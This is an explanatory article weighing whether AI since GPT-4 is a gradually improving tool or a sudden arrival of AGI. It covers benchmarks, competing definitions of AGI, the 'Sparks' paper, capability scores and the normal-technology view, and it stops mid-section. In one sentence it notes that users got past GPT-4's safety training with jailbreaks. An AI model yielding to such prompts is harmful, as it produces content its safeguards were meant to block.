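# Gradual tool or sudden arrival: how to read AI progress since GPT-4

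## GPT-4 and the questions in dispute

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that its makers train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model then used in the chatbot ChatGPT. Opinions of it split immediately. Microsoft researchers with early access described it in a paper commonly called "Sparks" as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as an early and limited system. The argument now concerns much stronger models and is usually framed as a choice between AI as a tool that improves gradually and AI as something that arrives suddenly, a framing that conflates several separate disagreements.

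### What GPT-4 was

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, the network worked through a very large body of text, partly public internet data and partly licensed material, repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit roughly the size of a word. Each wrong guess led to a small correction of the network's internal numbers. The resulting base model could continue almost any text. Because the data included right and wrong solutions to maths problems and good and bad reasoning, a question could draw any sort of continuation. OpenAI wrote on its release page that the base model needed careful prompting even to make it answer a question.

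The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), dealt with this. People rate the model's responses, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. RLHF changed GPT-4's manner much more than its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model and the adjusted model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

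OpenAI conceded that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation, but it showed on harder tasks, including those in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 answered 70.0% correctly and GPT-4 86.4%, so the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the score rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. On grade-school maths problems it rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, though OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice questions in GPT-4's training data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. OpenAI also translated MMLU into 26 other languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than any earlier language model had done in English.

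Some of GPT-4's abilities were new in kind. It accepted images as well as text, and one version could take in about 50 pages at a time. For ordinary use, it was better than GPT-3.5, but not overwhelmingly so. Human raters compared the two models' responses to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them.

OpenAI published a list of GPT-4's faults alongside these results. The model "hallucinated", or stated false things as fact, and made simple reasoning errors despite its competence elsewhere. It generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021 and did not learn from its experience. It could accept an obvious falsehood from a user, write code with security holes, and be confidently wrong without checking its work. The base model's stated confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but the match was worse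 after RLHF. Users could still get round the safety training with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse. News coverage repeated OpenAI's caution, including Guzman (2023), published on release day under the headline *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for publishing scores and limitations together. However, the report does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or the make-up of its data. Researchers who want to know how much of the later progress came simply from more compute therefore have to estimate how much GPT-4 used.

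OpenAI has retired GPT-4. It replaced the model in ChatGPT in 2025 but kept selling access through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI's schedule of shutdowns, *Deprecations*, records that the original March 2023 version was shut down on 26 March 2026. The schedule set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version, which the name "gpt-4" then referred to. In *Fim de uma era*, Batista (2026) reported the second shutdown in the Brazilian technology press four days after it happened, and endoflife.date, a reference site that accepts corrections from the public, also gives 23 October as the date. By November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns.

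Batista points out that some relatives of GPT-4 remained available after that day. The remaining versions of two later models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are available until 14 January 2027. The table on endoflife.date lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both from 17 November 2026, as the newest models in the main GPT line. Someone who formed an impression of AI by using GPT-4 was using software that OpenAI no longer offers.

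### What would count as AGI

Whether GPT-4 was an early AGI depends on the definition of AGI, and widely used definitions lead to different answers.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 clearly does not meet this definition, because it had little autonomy and OpenAI itself called it less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do any cognitive task that people can do. GPT-4 does not meet this definition either, because OpenAI lists learning from experience among the things it does not do, and every person does this.

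The third definition is a scale. In "Levels of AGI" (2023) Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems on two things at once, how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5:

- Emerging (level 1): equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
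- Competent (level 2): at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert (level 3): at least the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso (level 4): at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman (level 5): better than everyone.

A system can perform very well yet have almost no breadth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its contemporaries as "emerging AGI", the lowest grade in this definition. So GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT that year, meets that grade but fails the other two definitions outright.

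A system could also meet only one of those other two definitions. A program that did most paid office work better than people but never learned anything new on the job might well meet OpenAI's definition, but it would fail Hassabis's. It might fail OpenAI's as well if "economically valuable work" includes manual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar point about systems that could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because they cannot fold clothes or drive cars.

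AGI is defined so loosely that the claimed dates for its arrival are years apart. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and skill as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were already general though barely articulate. That would put AGI before GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the companies took up the term, thinks today's systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to consume the whole internet to learn.

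One response is to split the term AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates weak AGI (average human level across tasks), partial AGI (expert level on most tasks, with limited autonomy) and full AGI (roughly all human intellectual work, without help). Others would drop the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that there is no clear finish line because abilities arrive unevenly, and that governments should instead watch three abilities in particular: cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is the wrong yardstick because it is a collection of specialised skills, not a universal competence, and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills.

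These objections seem right about measurement, but the term is still needed because people on every side of the dispute use it to state their positions.

### Level, rate, shape and impact

Even with an agreed definition, "gradual or sudden" would still be ambiguous between four questions.

Level is how capable the best system is at a given moment, measured against people or a fixed task. The dispute over whether GPT-4 was an early AGI is about level, and it could remain unresolved even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Rate is how much the level changes in a month or a year.

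Shape refers to whether the change follows a trend. A discontinuity here means a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Fast growth along a steep curve doesn't count, even if people find it startling.

Impact is how quickly the effects reach work, science and daily life, and it can lag well behind level. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. OpenAI demonstrated its image input in March 2023 but didn't give it to paying ChatGPT users until that September. Those delays were inside a single company, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, takes longer. AI can also have an impact without exceeding its user's level. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, but does it faster, so he gets more done.

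People most often confuse the rate of progress with its shape, meaning whether it is smooth or sudden. In an invented example, two laboratories start with models that can complete tasks that take a person ten minutes. At laboratory A, that length doubles steadily every four months, so after two years its models can handle tasks of 640 minutes, or more than ten hours. At laboratory B, nothing changes for 23 months, and then one release raises the length from ten minutes to thirty. That is a real jump, but B is still far behind, since A passed thirty minutes in its seventh month. A's progress was fast and smooth, while B's was slow overall and came all at once. Someone who tried only A's first and last models would probably call its progress sudden too.

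GPT-4's own training shows how the answer on shape can depend on the measure. Before the run finished, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, its average error in predicting text, from much smaller models. It fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates error to the resources used in training:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, and a and b are constants fitted to the small models. Because b is negative, each tenfold increase in C shrinks the rest of the error by the same proportion. (If b were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase would remove about 11% of it.) The forecast was accurate even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on most of the HumanEval programming problems almost as accurately, although it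 left out the 15 hardest and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where luck made the outcome misleading. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, and OpenAI cited the task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. GPT-4's average error, meanwhile, followed the predicted curve. Arguments about jumps are hard to settle partly because each side can correctly cite one of these results.

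Four broad views have formed since GPT-4, each answering the disputed questions differently. The arrival view is that general intelligence began with GPT-4 or has come since. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued a version of this in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The normal-technology view takes its name from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to be a powerful general-purpose tool whose effects spread over decades. The continuous-and-fast view is that GPT-4 was an early point on a smooth, steep curve that soon passes human level. Altman holds this view, as does Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The missing-ingredient view is that language models lack something human-level intelligence requires, so reaching it will take a new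 method. Its best-known defenders are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Not all of these views conflict. Someone could accept the arrival view on the level of capability and the normal-technology view on impact. The arrival and continuous-and-fast views could agree on every measurement and differ only over where AGI begins. The normal-technology and continuous-and-fast views both allow for smooth progress but disagree most sharply about impact. The missing-ingredient view is the only one in which the next large step depends on a break with the present method.

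| View and holders | Level | Rate | Shape | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (Agüera y Arcas, Norvig) | Already general, though uneven | Skill still rising | Generality came with language | Left open |
| Normal technology (Narayanan, Kapoor) | Strong tools, patchy at real work | Quick in the laboratory, slower in products | Gradual | Decades |
| Continuous and fast (Altman, Amodei) | GPT-4 well short of human level | Steep, past human level soon | Smooth curve | Large within years |
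| Missing ingredient (LeCun, Marcus) | Fluent, but short of real understanding | Test gains don't lead to human level | New method must come first | Useful now, transformative only later |

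## The view that general intelligence began to arrive with GPT-4

People who hold the arrival view concede most of GPT-4's faults. They argue that earlier AI systems each did the job they were trained for, while GPT-4 could attempt almost any task a person could describe. To them, this breadth is what "general" means. If they are right, later models have improved a general intelligence that already existed in 2023. The first detailed case for this view came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

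### The "Sparks" paper

The 155-page paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" came out in the same month as GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the machine learning foundations group at Microsoft Research, wrote it with 13 colleagues after several months with an early version of the model. They called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Their main reason, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), was that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields as different as mathematics, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting.

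As Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* recounts, the team used a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists had put forward in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. A machine can qualify because the definition lists abilities without specifying how a mind must produce them. But it also doesn't specify how many of them a system needs, or how much of each, so two readers can agree on everything GPT-4 did and still disagree about whether it qualified.

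Bubeck explained in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), an interview recorded that month, why the team mostly avoided benchmarks. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not tell which test questions it included. Google's BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, contains an identifying code that lets developers check whether a model was trained on it. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that the training data included the whole collection. He also thought that standard tests were too easy for GPT-4 and couldn't score conversation or style, where there is no single right answer.

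Tests designed for people had a different problem, because they left out abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it scored higher than every human user of the practice site. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate can remember what happened the day before, and GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next.

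The team therefore made up tasks that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. In the best-known one, Bubeck asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language that produces diagrams from code. GPT-4 had to write commands for shapes and positions without seeing the result. The picture was imperfect and rather abstract, but it had the right parts, including a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had published a unicorn in TikZ. The team then altered the code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, which it did. Bubeck argued in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a feature in Nature, that GPT-4 must have worked out which shapes formed the head and where a horn would go. He called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

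Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several other experiments. The researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows, with gaps between them, and resting the laptop on top to make a flat base for the next layer. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a program that judged someone's risk of diabetes from their age, sex, weight, height and blood tests.

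The proof about primes is in many textbooks, so only the verse was new. The horn is better evidence because the team had just changed the drawing themselves, so no text online could have contained the answer.

The paper also reported where GPT-4 failed. Bubeck's favourite example starts with 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588. GPT-4 had to change one digit to change the total in a specified way. If the target were 595, a person could try the digits one by one and find that changing the 3 to a 4 works. GPT-4 produced its answer word by word and couldn't try the options first, so it picked a digit more or less at random. The wrong choice then became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to justify the mistake.

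GPT-4 also made primary-school errors when adding two numbers, although it could solve some problems from mathematical olympiads. Writing out every step improved its arithmetic, but it often skipped steps. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, GPT-4 answered gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3.

The 1994 definition used in the paper includes planning and learning from experience, and GPT-4 fell short on both. Bubeck accepted this, agreeing with his interviewer that GPT-4 was AGI only in a lower-case sense, because it had no memory between sessions and users could not easily teach it new concepts. "Sparks" therefore effectively claims only that GPT-4 had several of the listed abilities over an unusually wide range of subjects, which is a weaker claim than its title suggests.

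### What outsiders could check

The paper divided researchers sharply. In *Is GPT-4 Intelligent?*, the summary of a talk at Ohio State University, Petrov reported that many in machine learning considered it a disgrace to the profession, while he and others found it insightful. He attributed the disagreement to scientists not knowing how to evaluate such large and opaque models.

The team had tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet adjusted to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the tests on the same model. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning research papers into "PR pitches". He pointed out that the team had described its own approach as subjective and informal in the paper's introduction.

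Gary Marcus objected in Communications of the ACM that nobody could properly test the central claim without access to the training data. He also relayed the computer scientist Ernest Davis's concern that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a puzzle invented to test GPT-4 might no longer be new the next time someone used it.

Bubeck invented tasks to get around not knowing what data the model had seen, but this only partly solves the problem. A tester can't be sure a task is new without knowing that data, and Bubeck had only a strong guess that the original unicorn task was new. Altering the drawing afterwards deals with the problem much better than thinking of an unusual request.

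Critics also complained that the authors had picked the examples. A striking answer proves that a model can do something once, but readers can't work out a failure rate from a collection of such answers. To their credit, the authors did print failures, but they sometimes claimed more than they had measured. Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" in the interview, although the model had failed a third of the HumanEval tasks.

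Microsoft also stood to gain from the claim. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, said they chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. This is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that the horn experiment was wrong.

I think Marcus's most durable objection was about wording.

He asked why, if GPT-4 could be an early and incomplete AGI, a calculator or Siri could not be one too. A calculator is easy to exclude because it does only one thing, but Siri is harder because it handles many kinds of request, though badly. A claim of incomplete generality needs some minimum standard, which "Sparks" did not set.

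GPT-4's exam results looked like firmer ground, because other people had set the questions. OpenAI's technical report gave it 298 points out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez re-examined that ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. The figure of 90 fitted the February sitting, when many candidates are trying again after failing in July and scores are lower. Against other groups, Martínez estimated, the same score ranked well below that:

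| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below the 69th percentile | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4 still passed the bar exam, but compared with people who qualified as lawyers, it scored about average overall and poorly on the essays, which are the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's written work.

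### The argument that AGI is already here

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further than Microsoft in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They held that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI, and that people would recognise this decades later. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards, but its users could program it with sequences, loops and conditions, so it could do many kinds of work that earlier machines couldn't. Later computers inherited this basic generality and improved on everything else.

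The essay describes the models as general in five ways, which are the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they handled, the languages they used and the instructions they could follow. The argument depends most on the instructions. A user can describe a new task or show a few examples of it, and the model attempts it with no further training, which researchers call in-context learning. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which it defines as opposites with the same number of letters. One sentence is enough to explain the task to the model, whereas the engineers of an older system had to foresee each task and prepare data for it.

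Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attributed the reluctance to call this AGI to doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special and worry about the economic effects. They shared the doubts about tests. When a person passes a medical exam, we assume they can do many related things, but a model may have been trained for that exact type of question. They were much less sympathetic to critics who required a particular design, such as one that manipulates explicit symbols. A good test can show whether a critic was right to predict that neural networks would fail it, but no result can refute the claim that a system that passes still doesn't count because of how it works. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the definition of AGI shouldn't include such a condition.

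In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) replied by comparing the essay to earlier overconfidence, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer.

The ENIAC comparison is imperfect because engineers can define programmability exactly, while nobody has an equally exact account of generality in a language model. The essay's claim is also narrower than its title. It covers competence at nearly any "information task" that people can do, that can be expressed in language and whose performance can be measured, which leaves out physical work and anything whose success is hard to score.

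In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks that reached a similar conclusion, based on much stronger models. As Johnson reported for the University of California, they arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges who chatted by text picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked actual people. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is for revolutionary discoveries. They held that current models had met the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third because hardly any human meets it.

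Most of their replies to objections hold language models to the same standard as people. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories too. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent.

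Philosophers criticized these replies in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the Nature article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then later calls it a human-centred bias to demand the tasks that involve a body. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour, since a table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any test through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks taking that into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

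Maudlin's table would be larger than the visible universe, as he admits, but it shows that good answers alone can't prove intelligence. It doesn't show that language models lack intelligence, because they are far too small to store a reply to everything. They must produce many of their answers some other way, and the dispute is about how they do so.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the Nature comment, objects that the comment's authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because someone might accept that a model is flexible and competent across many subjects but still deny that it meets a definition of AGI like OpenAI's.

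### A score for GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, tried to replace the yes-or-no argument with a measurement. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

Hendrycks and colleagues based the content of that definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, the two probably draw on a common ability. The theory groups narrow abilities under broad ones. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

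Each category's 10 points are split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or think), and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unexplained changes in the rules. Graders test the model on tasks for each skill and award the points by hand. Because there is no fixed set of questions, the test is harder to train for, but two graders can reach different totals.

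| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. GPT-5 didn't improve at all at storing new memories, retrieving old ones accurately or working quickly. The paper stops at GPT-5, so its scores don't describe the models of 2026, but its authors thought in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

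The scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 conflict with "Sparks". Bubeck thought GPT-4's theory of mind was indistinguishable from an adult's, but they gave it no points for theory of mind. They also gave it none for reasoning of any kind, though Bubeck thought the evidence of reasoning was undeniable. This may be partly because "Sparks" looked for impressive successes, while a grader awards points for doing a type of task reliably. The two papers also assessed different versions of GPT-4. The zero for vision, for instance, fits only the version the public first used, which didn't accept images.

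Supporters of the arrival view can fairly say that 100% is a high bar. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it means mastering everything tested, a higher standard than a college degree, so many people with general intelligence would presumably fall short. GPT-4's score of 27% therefore doesn't prove that it lacked generality. Its zero for long-term memory is harder to dismiss, because ordinary people have that ability and GPT-4 lacked it completely.

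Users often fail to notice this gap because developers work around it by giving a model a very long text to work from, or connecting it to a search engine, so that it seems to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Adding up the ten scores can hide the same gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the case of a system with 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories. Its speed earns 9 points towards AGI, although a system that can't retain anything new is a doubtful candidate for general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise draws attention to the use of an ordinary average:

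A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

Here each x is the percentage score on one ability. A strong score can make up for a weak one. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

With the geometric mean, a single zero makes the total zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero and thirty points of progress would disappear. Neither formula is correct in itself. The ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, while the geometric mean treats every ability as indispensable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead and recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

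### The declarations of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI sells the model, and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

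The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. The society, which has a research journal and conference on AGI, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test.

Astra's results were much stronger than those described in "Sparks." OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, though the puzzles' makers cautioned that solving them all would not prove AGI. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, so its abilities were still uneven, even if at a far higher level than GPT-4's.

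Several older proposals set entirely different tests. The coffee test requires a machine to go into a strange kitchen and make coffee, and the employment test requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. The society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped formalise and verify it. The announcement is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra is an AGI.

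### Whether arrival can be an event

The lack of an agreed threshold for AGI became a problem early for OpenAI and Microsoft, because they had written AGI into a contract. Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology lasted until OpenAI said that it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore decide when Microsoft lost that valuable access, and it stood to benefit from the loss. The two companies reportedly considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

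Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. OpenAI could no longer decide this itself, but the panel would still have had to choose a definition. Less depended on that choice, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models that came after AGI. The companies later replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates, so no one had to rule on whether AGI had arrived.

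Talk of arrival can be meaningful without an exact threshold. Chen and his co-authors accept that any precise line would be arbitrary, but argue that it is enough to have clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Similarly, children grow up even though nobody can name the day a particular child did so, except in law. On this reading, AGI arrives over a period, and there is little point in arguing about which model came first.

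People disagree about which abilities count as well as where to draw the line. Hassabis thinks a system must be able to learn from experience, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat breadth as the essential property, and Chen and his co-authors say that autonomy is unnecessary. Further progress would eventually settle a disagreement about the line alone, but a model can improve for years at mathematics and programming without changing the mind of someone who thinks it must also learn from experience.

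Arrival can be a definite event if people agree on the test beforehand. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said in advance that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, sees a similar merit in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which lists ten abilities, because nobody can drop one after seeing a model's results without openly revising the definition. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a model that performs only when prompted should count.

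GPT-4 did not meet the threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues later set. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not single it out as the beginning either, since their broader argument included weaker models such as LLaMA. The case for dating the arrival to March 2023 is mainly that many people first noticed the breadth of these systems then.

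## The view that AI is a tool whose effects spread over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrived with GPT-4, arrived later or has yet to come. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI changes the world when people use it, and that its use spreads only as fast as workers, firms and governments can adjust. They describe AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one.

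Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean "minor", as many readers assumed. They expect AI to take over more and more physical and mental tasks, until a large share of human work consists of directing and checking AI. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. They think nobody can usefully predict what comes after that, but they don't claim that progress will stop there. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they put their expectations about jobs at the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject.

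### From a method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies build applications with it. Individuals, teams and firms then decide whether to adopt those applications. Diffusion through the wider society comes last, and it may require changes to company structures, laws and social norms. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, illustrated the stages with software and called the last one "adaptation":

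| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability, the cost of learning from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what the product is good for and where it fails |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising work, changing rules and institutions |

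Speeding up the first stage doesn't automatically speed up the others. OpenAI can give a new model to every ChatGPT user in a day, but each user still has to learn which tasks to trust it with.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes are serious. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict what individuals will do and help decide how to treat them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to understand, so testers have more trouble foreseeing how they will fail.

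The essay's best example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old patient records contain that information, but it isn't available yet when a hospital needs an early warning. Regulators exist partly to catch such mistakes before they harm patients, and their checks take time.

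Learning from real use is slow for a different reason. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. It could learn this quickly because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because developers couldn't put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to collect data. Each version had to be safe enough before they could expand testing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra divided this limit into two delays. Developers must wait for the data to come in, and people may not want to be test subjects while the product is still making mistakes.

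Office work has a milder version of the same problem. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so an AI system can't learn it from documents. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with an AI company. The system may then have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm. New scientific and social knowledge often requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

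### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they write that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards, or until around 1920.

Factory owners were slow to adopt electric power partly because replacing the steam engine alone gained them little. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so every machine had to stand where the shafts could reach it. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor left that layout unchanged.

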